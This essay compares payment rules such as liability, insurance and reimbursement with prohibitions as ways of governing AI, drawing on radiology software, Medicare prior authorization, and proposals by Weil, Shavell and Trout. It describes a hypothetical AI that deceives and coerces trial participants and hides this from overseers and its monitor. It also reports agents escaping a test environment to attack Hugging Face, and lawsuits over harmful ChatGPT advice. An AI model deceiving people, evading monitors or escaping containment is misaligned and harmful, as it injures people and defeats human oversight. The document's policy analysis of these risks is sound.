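# Governing AI use through payment rules rather than prohibitions

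## Payment rules and prohibitions: what each one does

Governments control dangerous activities in two main ways. A prohibition bans an activity outright, or bans it for anyone without a licence or approval. A payment rule keeps the activity legal but influences conduct by determining who pays for it or for the damage it does. Both are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). A city applies a prohibition when it keeps a restaurant closed until the restaurant passes a safety inspection. A court applies a payment rule when it makes a demolition firm pay for a neighbour's broken windows, even if the firm handled its explosives carefully.

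The payment rules that matter for AI are liability, insurance and reimbursement conditions. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. Insurance moves that cost to an insurer, which charges a premium and can set conditions on coverage. A reimbursement condition is a requirement that a hospital or vendor must meet before a payer will pay for a service or tool. The payer is the public programme or private insurer that pays for a patient's care.

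In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sorts such rules by when the law intervenes. Some prevent the act, as a fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. Others punish the act whether or not harm follows, as a fine does for a hotel without sprinklers. A suit for damages comes only after harm. Shavell also considers who starts enforcement, since a safety inspector can act alone but a court has to wait for a victim to sue.

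### One scan reader under five rules

Suppose a hospital wants to use software to look for tumours on scans, which radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) do now. Two kinds of prohibition and three kinds of payment rule could govern this use.

| Rule | Who decides | When | On what information | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Legislature or health regulator | Before any use | A judgement about the whole class of software | Fines or loss of a licence, even if no patient came to harm |
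| Licence | Safety agency | Before sale | The developer's tests of this product | The sale is unlawful, and the agency can stop it |
| Lawsuit | Court, once a patient sues | After harm | What happened to one patient | Damages |
| Insurer's condition of cover | Insurer | Before harm, at each renewal | Past claims and the hospital's safeguards | A higher premium, or no cover for the loss |
| Reimbursement condition | Payer | Before payment | Studies of whether the tool helps patients | No payment, though the hospital may use the tool at its own expense |

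New York comes close to having the ban. In March 2026 the head of the country's largest public hospital system asked fellow hospital chiefs why they should not press the state to let AI read images "without a radiologist", as Radiology Business reported in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. Radiologists would then check only the images that the AI flagged. The federal *Quality standards* in eCFR require every physician who interprets mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen breasts, to have a state medical licence. A rule about who may read a scan can exclude software working alone without mentioning AI, and it applies however accurate the software is. An executive in the New York debate said that for women not at high risk a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The figure is that low partly because few women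 in that group have cancer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants the licence. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA must find the product "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorized AI devices at about 1,450. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, using a slightly earlier count, puts radiology's share at 76%. The developer Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of scan-reading software from this review under certain conditions, and the FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that clearing one product does not show that its maker would develop the next one properly.

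If the software is on the market and a tumour goes unnoticed, the patient can sue. Courts usually apply a negligence standard, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for any harm it causes, careless or not. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. The choice of rule affects both how carefully people carry out an activity and how much of it they do. Under negligence, a hospital that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the tumours that the software still misses, so it can ignore those misses when deciding how many scans to give the software. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm from those misses too.

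American malpractice law generally puts negligence on the physician even when AI was involved, while hospitals may share the cost and vendors face limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Whether a jury holds a radiologist liable for a given mistake can also depend on which statistics it hears. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed. The share fell to a third when the experimenters told jurors how often an all-clear from the AI is wrong.

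An insurer can act before a hospital's AI software misses a tumour. It can charge the hospital more for using unproven software, require a radiologist to confirm each result, or write an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from cover. Scholars use "regulation by insurance" to mean reducing harm through pricing, inspection and conditions of cover. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, take insurance against cyberattacks as the precedent, since insurers there cut premiums for good security and refuse customers whose security is too weak. The danger is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's analysis, the outcome depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can see how carefully the hospital works can set the premium to match, which preserves the incentive. Otherwise, full cover would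 weaken the incentive, and the usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer.

Finally, a payer could refuse to pay for the software's readings until the vendor produced studies showing that patients do better with it. A hospital could still run the software at its own expense. In practice, the two kinds of rule sometimes overlap. If a payer covers most of a hospital's patients, its refusal to pay can end a use almost as surely as a ban, and a law that requires insurance for an activity prohibits it for anyone no insurer will accept.

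### Shavell's four factors

Whether a payment rule or a prohibition works better depends on the activity. The standard account, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), compares liability with rules that constrain conduct directly. It bases the choice on four factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether a victim is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

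Shavell had put the reasoning into algebra a year earlier, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when each party picks the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only liability minimises something else:

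x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that a victim sues, and y is the party's assets, which limit what it can pay. If a vendor could do $10 million of harm but owns only $2 million and has an even chance of being sued, its expected payment is $1 million, so it will take only the care appropriate to a harm of that size. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, and so too little reason to prevent it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, this problem matters for firms with considerable assets only in large catastrophes.

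The regulator in the model can compel care from a party with no money, but it does not know each party's h. It must therefore set one standard for all, and its best choice is the level of care that suits the average risk. Safe parties then take too much care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, when assets are small, or when parties are similar enough for one standard to fit, while liability works better when parties differ a lot and can pay. In between, Shavell finds that the two work best together, with a standard lower than it would be without liability, because fear of liability pushes the more dangerous parties to exceed it. If lawsuits are unlikely enough and assets small enough, liability adds nothing to the standard.

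Sometimes the state knows more than the parties do. Shavell's 2003 work gives the example of an insecticide that causes cancer, which the state knows but users do not. Threatening those users with damages would achieve little, so the state should either ban the product or warn them of the danger.

A rule that applies before harm occurs can also deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages. Suppose an act is worth $50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, so the act is not worth allowing. Damages deter only someone with at least $500 to lose, since a 10% chance of losing $500 has an expected cost of $50. A $100 fine that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone who has at least $50.

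Running costs differ because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a licensing agency must examine every product, including the harmless ones. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the tort system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that about half of awards reach victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme, which pays claims without a tort suit.

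Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law already broadly follows these factors. It leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health or the environment.

Some facts about the scan reader favour liability and others count against it. A hospital knows its own patients and equipment better than any agency does, which favours liability. But developers may know less about their own products than one would hope. For one type of scan-reading software, the FDA found that it had put every product it cleared over several years on hold first, in each case partly because of the product's performance tests or their results. Most hospitals could probably pay for one missed tumour, but a small vendor could not pay if its software repeated the same error across hundreds of hospitals. Of the 740 manufacturers in AuntMinnie's count, 67.8% have only one authorized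 device, which suggests that many are small. Lawsuits are also uncertain, because a patient may learn of a missed tumour years later, if at all, and then has to show that an earlier reading would have changed the outcome.

Shavell compared courts with regulators, and a payer is not much like either. A payer can withhold money without a lawsuit or a wealthy defendant, because it still has the money. But it needs to know which uses deserve payment, so it shares the regulator's problem of judging many different cases by one standard. It also saves money when it refuses to pay, at least in the short run.

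### Prior authorization and the two Medicare systems

American health care has used a payment rule of this kind for decades. In utilization review, a payer checks before, during or after care whether that care meets its coverage rules. Prior authorization is the form of review in which payment depends on approval before care. Researchers have had time to measure its effects on spending, patients, and the behaviour of doctors and insurers, while no payment rule written for AI has a comparable record.

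Much of that record comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. About half of its 67 million members have traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance, according to The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026). Traditional Medicare is fee-for-service, meaning it pays for each service delivered, whatever the result. It generally doesn't require advance approval. The other half are in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare pays private plans a fixed sum per member to cover the same benefits.

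Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by doing more, which rewards unnecessary care. Medicare Advantage plans have the opposite incentive to refuse care, because they keep what they do not spend. They use prior authorization widely, as the health policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Both systems also give people a reason to upcode, which means recording a patient or visit as more serious or complex than it was in order to be paid more.

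Suppose the scan reader flags a spot on the lung of a Medicare Advantage member, and her doctor orders a second, more detailed scan that requires prior authorization from her plan. The doctor's office sends the plan a request with her records. The plan compares them with its coverage criteria, which for basic benefits must be the same as traditional Medicare's. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, the plan may then approve the scan, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for more information. Since January 2026, it has had seven days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent, according to Brevy's *Medicare prior authorization rules*. The earlier limit for ordinary requests was 14 days, which still appears in CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart*.

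After a denial, the doctor can often ask for a "peer-to-peer", a call with one of the plan's own doctors. But for urgent hospital admissions, the insurer Priority Health now treats the call as "informational only", according to its *Peer-to-peer update for Medicare inpatient acute authorizations*, and a doctor who disagrees must appeal.

Medicare gives Advantage members five levels of appeal. The doctor has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider, and the plan then has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours in an urgent case, according to ACAAI's *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*. If the plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, who has the same deadlines. The last three levels are an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council, which has no statutory deadline, and a federal court. In a non-urgent case, the first decision and two reviews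 can take 67 days, not counting the time the doctor needs to file. The plan never forbids the scan, but a patient who cannot pay for it herself goes without it unless an appeal succeeds.

Prior authorization is also now a high-stakes use of AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that 84% of 93 insurance companies surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning for tasks that include utilization management and prior authorization. Doctors use AI to write the requests, and patients use it to write appeals. Traditional Medicare followed in January 2026 with WISeR, a six-state pilot in which technology companies review requests for 14 kinds of procedures and devices and earn a share of the savings. Some states have responded with prohibitions. A Georgia law, for example, forbids health insurers to issue a denial by AI unless a licensed healthcare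 provider has reviewed and approved it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

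## The case for liability: making those who cause harm pay for it

When a company releases an AI model, it earns revenue and its customers benefit, but some of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the deal. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil bases his case for liability on that remedy in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, such as careless driving or medical malpractice. Weil wants it to be the main way of governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), with other rules covering what it misses.

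A government could also tax an externality. Weil thinks a tax suits climate change because economists can estimate how much damage an additional ton of carbon dioxide does, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects that nobody can estimate in advance how much risk a given training run adds, but that a court can often identify the system and its developer once someone has been hurt. He therefore prefers to make developers pay after their systems cause harm.

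Gabriel Weil's first complaint about present law is that it relies on negligence, where reasonable care mostly means following established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still impose a large risk on others. It would also gain little from inventing a better safeguard. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he wants a lab to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care, which gives it a reason to look for safeguards that no court or regulator has thought of, or to delay a release until it has them.

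### What a $1 million precaution is worth to the firm

Suppose a firm can spend $1 million a year on monitoring that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $2 million to $0.5 million a year. This saves $0.5 million more than the monitoring costs, so society is better off if the firm does it. As in Shavell's model, whether the firm gains depends on its assets and on how often victims with a valid claim sue. The figures below assume strict liability.

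| Firm | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | With it | Saving | Worth $1m to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, and victims always sue | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Has $40m in assets, and victims always sue | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m | No |
| Can pay in full, but half of victims never sue | $1.0m | $0.25m | $0.75m | No |
| Has $40m in assets, and half of victims never sue | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.3m | No |

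The firm with $40 million is judgment-proof for the other $60 million of the harm. The precaution is worth its cost to the firm only if the probability of a suit multiplied by the amount the firm could pay reaches about $67 million. This requires at least $67 million in assets if victims always sue, or suits in at least two-thirds of cases if the firm can pay in full.

Negligence can do better than strict liability on this one decision. If the court knows about the monitoring and considers it careless to go without, a firm that pays for it owes nothing afterwards, and so saves the whole $2 million. But the court may not know about it if the technology is new. Victims also bear the remaining 0.5% risk, worth $0.5 million a year, just as they bear the harm from tumours that a careful hospital's software misses.

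Even a lab with $100 billion in assets could pay for only a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and victims could collect that money only if the courts were still working.

### Charging for catastrophes in smaller cases

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the plaintiff's loss. They can add punitive damages, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. When a system causes harm small enough for its developer to pay for, Weil would use punitive damages to also charge the developer for the catastrophe the system could have caused but did not.

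He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from both its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, and they sue. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.
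2. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion.
3. The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. The court divides the $2 billion among the 100 plaintiffs as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

A court could not collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe, but it might collect $2 billion after the drug trial. A developer that expects to pay the smaller sum would take the catastrophic risk into account when deciding whether to deploy.

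Weil told AXRP that the size of the award would depend on how much uninsurable risk the deployment created, and on how far the steps that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger one. His proposal also needs a line between insurable and uninsurable harm. He believes policies now top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. If a firm could show it had $100 billion of cover, the line would rise to that amount.

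The $2 billion award matches the risk only if every deployment of this kind leads to a case like the drug trial. If only one in ten does, the award must be $20 billion to have the same effect on the developer's decision, and that is more than the largest insurance policies Weil knows of. The rarer these smaller cases are, the larger each award must be, until the developer can't pay the award either.

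Punitive damages also face legal barriers. They require proof of malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff can rarely show in an AI developer, though Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement. The constitutional limit on their size is harder to change, because a statute can't simply override it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil has some precedent on his side. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court let stand a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss.

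The award also depends on the 0.2% estimate, and experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk from AI. If a jury believed an expert who put the risk at 0.002%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen one system fail. He doesn't need each jury to be right, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That works if juries err in both directions about equally, but it is less clear that they would with injured plaintiffs in front of them.

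Weil acknowledges that the scheme can fail in two ways. If a dangerous system is unlikely to cause a smaller incident first, there is no case in which to award the damages. A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the small incidents that does little to prevent the catastrophe. For example, it could stop its models from deceiving trial participants without finding out why they deceive anyone. Weil's second factor would reduce punitive damages in such cases, giving developers less reason to pursue the wrong fix, but they would then not have to pay for the catastrophic risk.

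*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes further problems that damages can't address. Safety research is a public good. A lab that discovers a better method can't easily stop its rivals from using it, so it captures only part of the value and will do too little of the research even if it pays for all the harm it causes. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies. Election interference is unlikely to give anyone grounds to sue. A court also couldn't sensibly make a lab pay damages because its publications helped competitors catch up and so pushed the leaders to hurry. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, and officials running a nationalised lab would care more about politics than about damages.

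### Objections from regulation, contract and insurance

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which treats tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. Several of the paper's reasons rest on the two weak points in the table above, limited assets and missing lawsuits. For example, if an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

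Critics of liability also worry that the boldest releases may come from whichever company most underestimates its own risk, because liability deters only developers that believe they are dangerous. A safety requirement binds that company whatever it believes. Cases can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most settle first, so courts have few chances to clarify the law. A negligence rule may also discourage testing, because a developer that documents a danger creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use.

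Weil would deal with the delay through legislation that announces strict liability and punitive damages in advance. To guard against overconfident developers, he would require insurance, so that an insurer also has to accept the risk. He also doubts that regulators could write adequate rules, because agencies know less than the labs do, and the labs themselves don't know how to make very capable systems safe. That is a good argument against relying only on detailed rules, but a weaker one against requirements to test a model or report incidents, which a regulator can impose without knowing how to make the systems safe.

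The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Weil accepts some direct regulation as long as it doesn't displace lawsuits, and van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of laws that would shield developers from suits merely because they complied with regulations. Both positions are close to the result of Shavell's model, in which a safety standard and liability operate together.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely more on contracts. He thinks the parties to a transaction are best placed to decide who bears the harms they can foresee, and he imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each use. A developer might cover a florist's losses generously but take on much less of a hospital's risk. In return for joining the system, developers would gain protection from tort claims.

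A reader of Ball's essay objected that the hard cases involve bystanders who never signed a contract with the developer. What a bystander would accept in a contract depends on what she could win in court without one. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but if they provide too little and the liability shield applies, she bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it far more easily. Ball excludes catastrophes from the scheme. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent them, since managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

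Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability because it could work against victims' interests. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette published on a law blog, he points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. If a developer is strictly liable, its insurer covers the same injuries again, and the developer passes the premium on in its prices. Customers could then pay more for this second layer of insurance than the extra safety is worth to them.

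The strength of this objection depends on how much coverage overlaps. Many American health insurers can reclaim what they paid from a patient's damages, and Medicare has a legal right to do so, which reduces the duplication but adds paperwork. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to insured people. It has little bearing on catastrophes, because no health insurance is designed to absorb them.

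### The law in late 2026

American tort law already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a lab can owe damages if it carelessly develops or releases a model that injures people or damages property, although in 2024 they found few if any rulings on general-purpose models. Strict liability is harder to obtain because courts seldom add to the list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Courts also apply partly strict rules to defective products, but they have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one. Even for products, Hyperdimensional notes, courts now tend to judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test.

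California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It sets no general duty of care towards people a model might harm, so their claims still depend on ordinary tort law. If a developer didn't follow its published framework, a jury might count that against it.

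The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both.

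The directive has gaps that matter for Weil's argument. It compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to their private property or data, so a company whose servers an AI agent broke into could not claim under it. In most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, yet Weil wants developers to pay for undiscovered dangers. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both texts as reflecting a growing recognition that people harmed by AI struggle to prove their case.

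In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack looks a lot like one of Weil's smaller incidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar case two years earlier as an example of possible negligence, with a computer worm in place of the agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

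If that number is right, smaller incidents are not rare, which supports Weil's argument. It also suggests that few of them reach a court, since outsiders can't sue over events they never hear about. A state attorney general can partly make up for this by suing without waiting for a victim and by issuing subpoenas before filing. According to the complaint, though, OpenAI's responses to the subpoenas contained little beyond public material.

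California's suit against OpenAI seeks different remedies from the ones Weil proposes. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, and accuses the company of misleading people about its safeguards. It wants civil penalties, a court order, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The penalties and surrendered profits would work as a payment rule, but neither depends on how bad the attack could have been. The court order would set rules for how OpenAI may operate, much as a regulator might. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

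Nine other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and its claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more followed on October 14, mainly accusing the company of promising safety while its products harmed people, especially children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, one advocacy group and its partners filed four private suits, on top of a dozen earlier ones. The sums could be large. The October suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

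These cases will also test what a developer should have foreseen. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide whether OpenAI was careful enough, but it would still have to decide whether OpenAI, rather than the gunman, caused the deaths.

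### Who pays when clinical AI errs

When a radiologist and scan-reading software both miss a tumour, the court judges the radiologist by what a competent colleague would have done. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys software that doesn't suit its patients or ignores signs that the software is failing.

The vendor is harder to hold liable. The patient may first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and then that its design was defective. The vendor can reply that a doctor made the final decision. Its contract with the hospital may protect it further, since software companies usually disclaim liability for the results of using their products. A disclaimer doesn't bind a patient who never signed it, but it can stop the hospital from recovering from the vendor what it paid her.

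A federal licence can block a patient's suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, bars most state-law claims that an approved device was unsafe. The Court had decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't have this effect. Most AI devices are cleared this way, so their makers can still be sued.

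Liability therefore falls most heavily on the doctor, while the vendor is most able to fix the software. Suppose the $1 million precaution is retraining a scan reader that hundreds of hospitals use, and the vendor expects to pay a fifth of the damages. Retraining would save the vendor only $0.3 million, so it leaves the software alone. The doctors and hospitals would save the other $1.2 million, but none of them can retrain it. They could offer to pay more for a safer product if they could tell which one was safer. As Hyperdimensional observes, a doctor who wants to know whether using a model risks a malpractice claim needs good evaluations of that model.

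A radiologist can protect her patients and herself by reading every scan again, but this uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Fear of lawsuits could therefore keep a radiologist on every scan even in a state where no law requires one. If hospitals let software clear scans alone, as the head of New York's public hospitals has proposed, patients with a missed tumour would have no radiologist to blame and would have to sue the hospital or the vendor.

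People are already suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. A Florida pastor says its advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This argument may matter because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. If a court agrees with the parents, the ban on unlicensed medical practice would help them collect damages from OpenAI.

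## The case for insurance: letting insurers set safety conditions

Liability insurers make about 90% of the payments that tort victims receive, according to an estimate Cristian Trout cites in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. A firm that fears a lawsuit may therefore care more about its premium and policy terms than about the damages. As in Shavell's analysis, whether these make the firm more careful depends on what the insurer can observe.

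### How an insurer can act as a regulator

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a leading case for leaving some regulation to insurers. They compared an insurer to a regulator because both have to estimate how much harm an activity will do and which precautions are worth taking, and to a court because both have to verify claims and work out who caused what. Unlike a regulator or a court, an insurer loses money when it gets these judgements wrong.

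Insurers can influence customers by charging riskier ones more or by making them pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible. They can also monitor customers, as nuclear insurers do by inspecting power plants and car insurers do with devices that record how people drive. They can require safeguards too. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from computer attacks, often require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. Insurers can refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms, and they can refuse to cover customers who seem too dangerous.

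Some insurers work on safety itself. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. An insurer can gain by reducing the risk that people pay it to cover. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents, and safer customers let it charge less than its rivals.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that an insurer that pays to make a factory safer may lose the factory next year to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the work. They also object to counting deductibles as a tool of insurance, because a deductible is the part of the loss that nobody insured. And an insurer can cut its costs by helping customers escape liability, which does nothing for the people they harm.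 Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits and did much less to improve the workplace.

Car insurance offers evidence for both sides. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), whom Trout also cites, found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out cover. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored.

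### When a premium rewards a precaution

The $1 million precaution from the discussion of liability shows why monitoring matters. It cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 0.5%, but a firm with only $40 million in assets will not pay for it. Suppose a law now requires this firm to insure against the full $100 million. Assume also that the insurer charges only the expected cost of claims, the firm has $500 million in revenue, strict liability applies, and victims always sue.

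| Arrangement | Firm's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With it, before the $1m | Saving | Worth $1m to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m | No |
| Full cover, and the insurer checks for the precaution | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Full cover, priced at 0.4% of revenue | $2.0m | $2.0m | Nothing | No |
| Cover above a $20m deductible, priced at 0.32% of revenue | $2.0m | $1.7m | $0.3m | No |

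If the insurer checks the firm's precautions, the firm bears the whole expected harm each year through its premium, even though it could never pay for the harm itself. If the insurer bases the premium on revenue instead, the firm has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. A deductible restores some of that reason, but to restore enough it would have to reach the $67 million threshold from the earlier example, which is more than the firm has.

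The insurer could instead refuse to cover any firm that lacks the precaution. It would not need to set premiums precisely, but it would still have to know that the precaution is worth requiring and be able to tell a working version from a sham.

Compulsory cover has worked in at least one industry full of small firms with few assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to carry financial cover for environmental damage, about 6% left the market immediately, many of them with poor environmental records, and pollution fell across the industry.

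If a firm's premium is based on revenue, it pays twice as much when it sells twice as much. This discourages the firm from growing too fast, even if it doesn't make the firm more careful. Trout defends crude pricing on this ground because he thinks competition pushes AI companies to deploy their systems too widely as well as too carelessly. But revenue is a poor measure of the danger of a system that nobody has bought yet, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

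### Trout's model of the net effect

Trout published his model in December 2025. It starts from how far firms fall short of the right level of care before they have insurance, a shortfall that this formula calls D. Insurance then adds moral hazard, M, and the insurer's own efforts take some of the shortfall away, R. What remains is

D + M − R

Insurance reduces harm only if R is greater than M. If D is zero, firms already take the right amount of care, and an insurer can at most undo the moral hazard it has created. Insurance can therefore improve safety only where firms' incentives are already flawed.

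That leads Trout to look for places where D is large. He expects it to be small when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and when accidents are frequent enough for firms to learn from them. He expects it to be large for rare disasters that hit outsiders. In frontier AI he finds several causes:

- Safety research costs a lot up front and, as Weil also notes, mostly benefits rivals.
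- Companies are racing for market share and believe their survival depends on it.
- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for nuclear power, but each company counts only its own share of that damage.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, a problem that critics of liability also raise.

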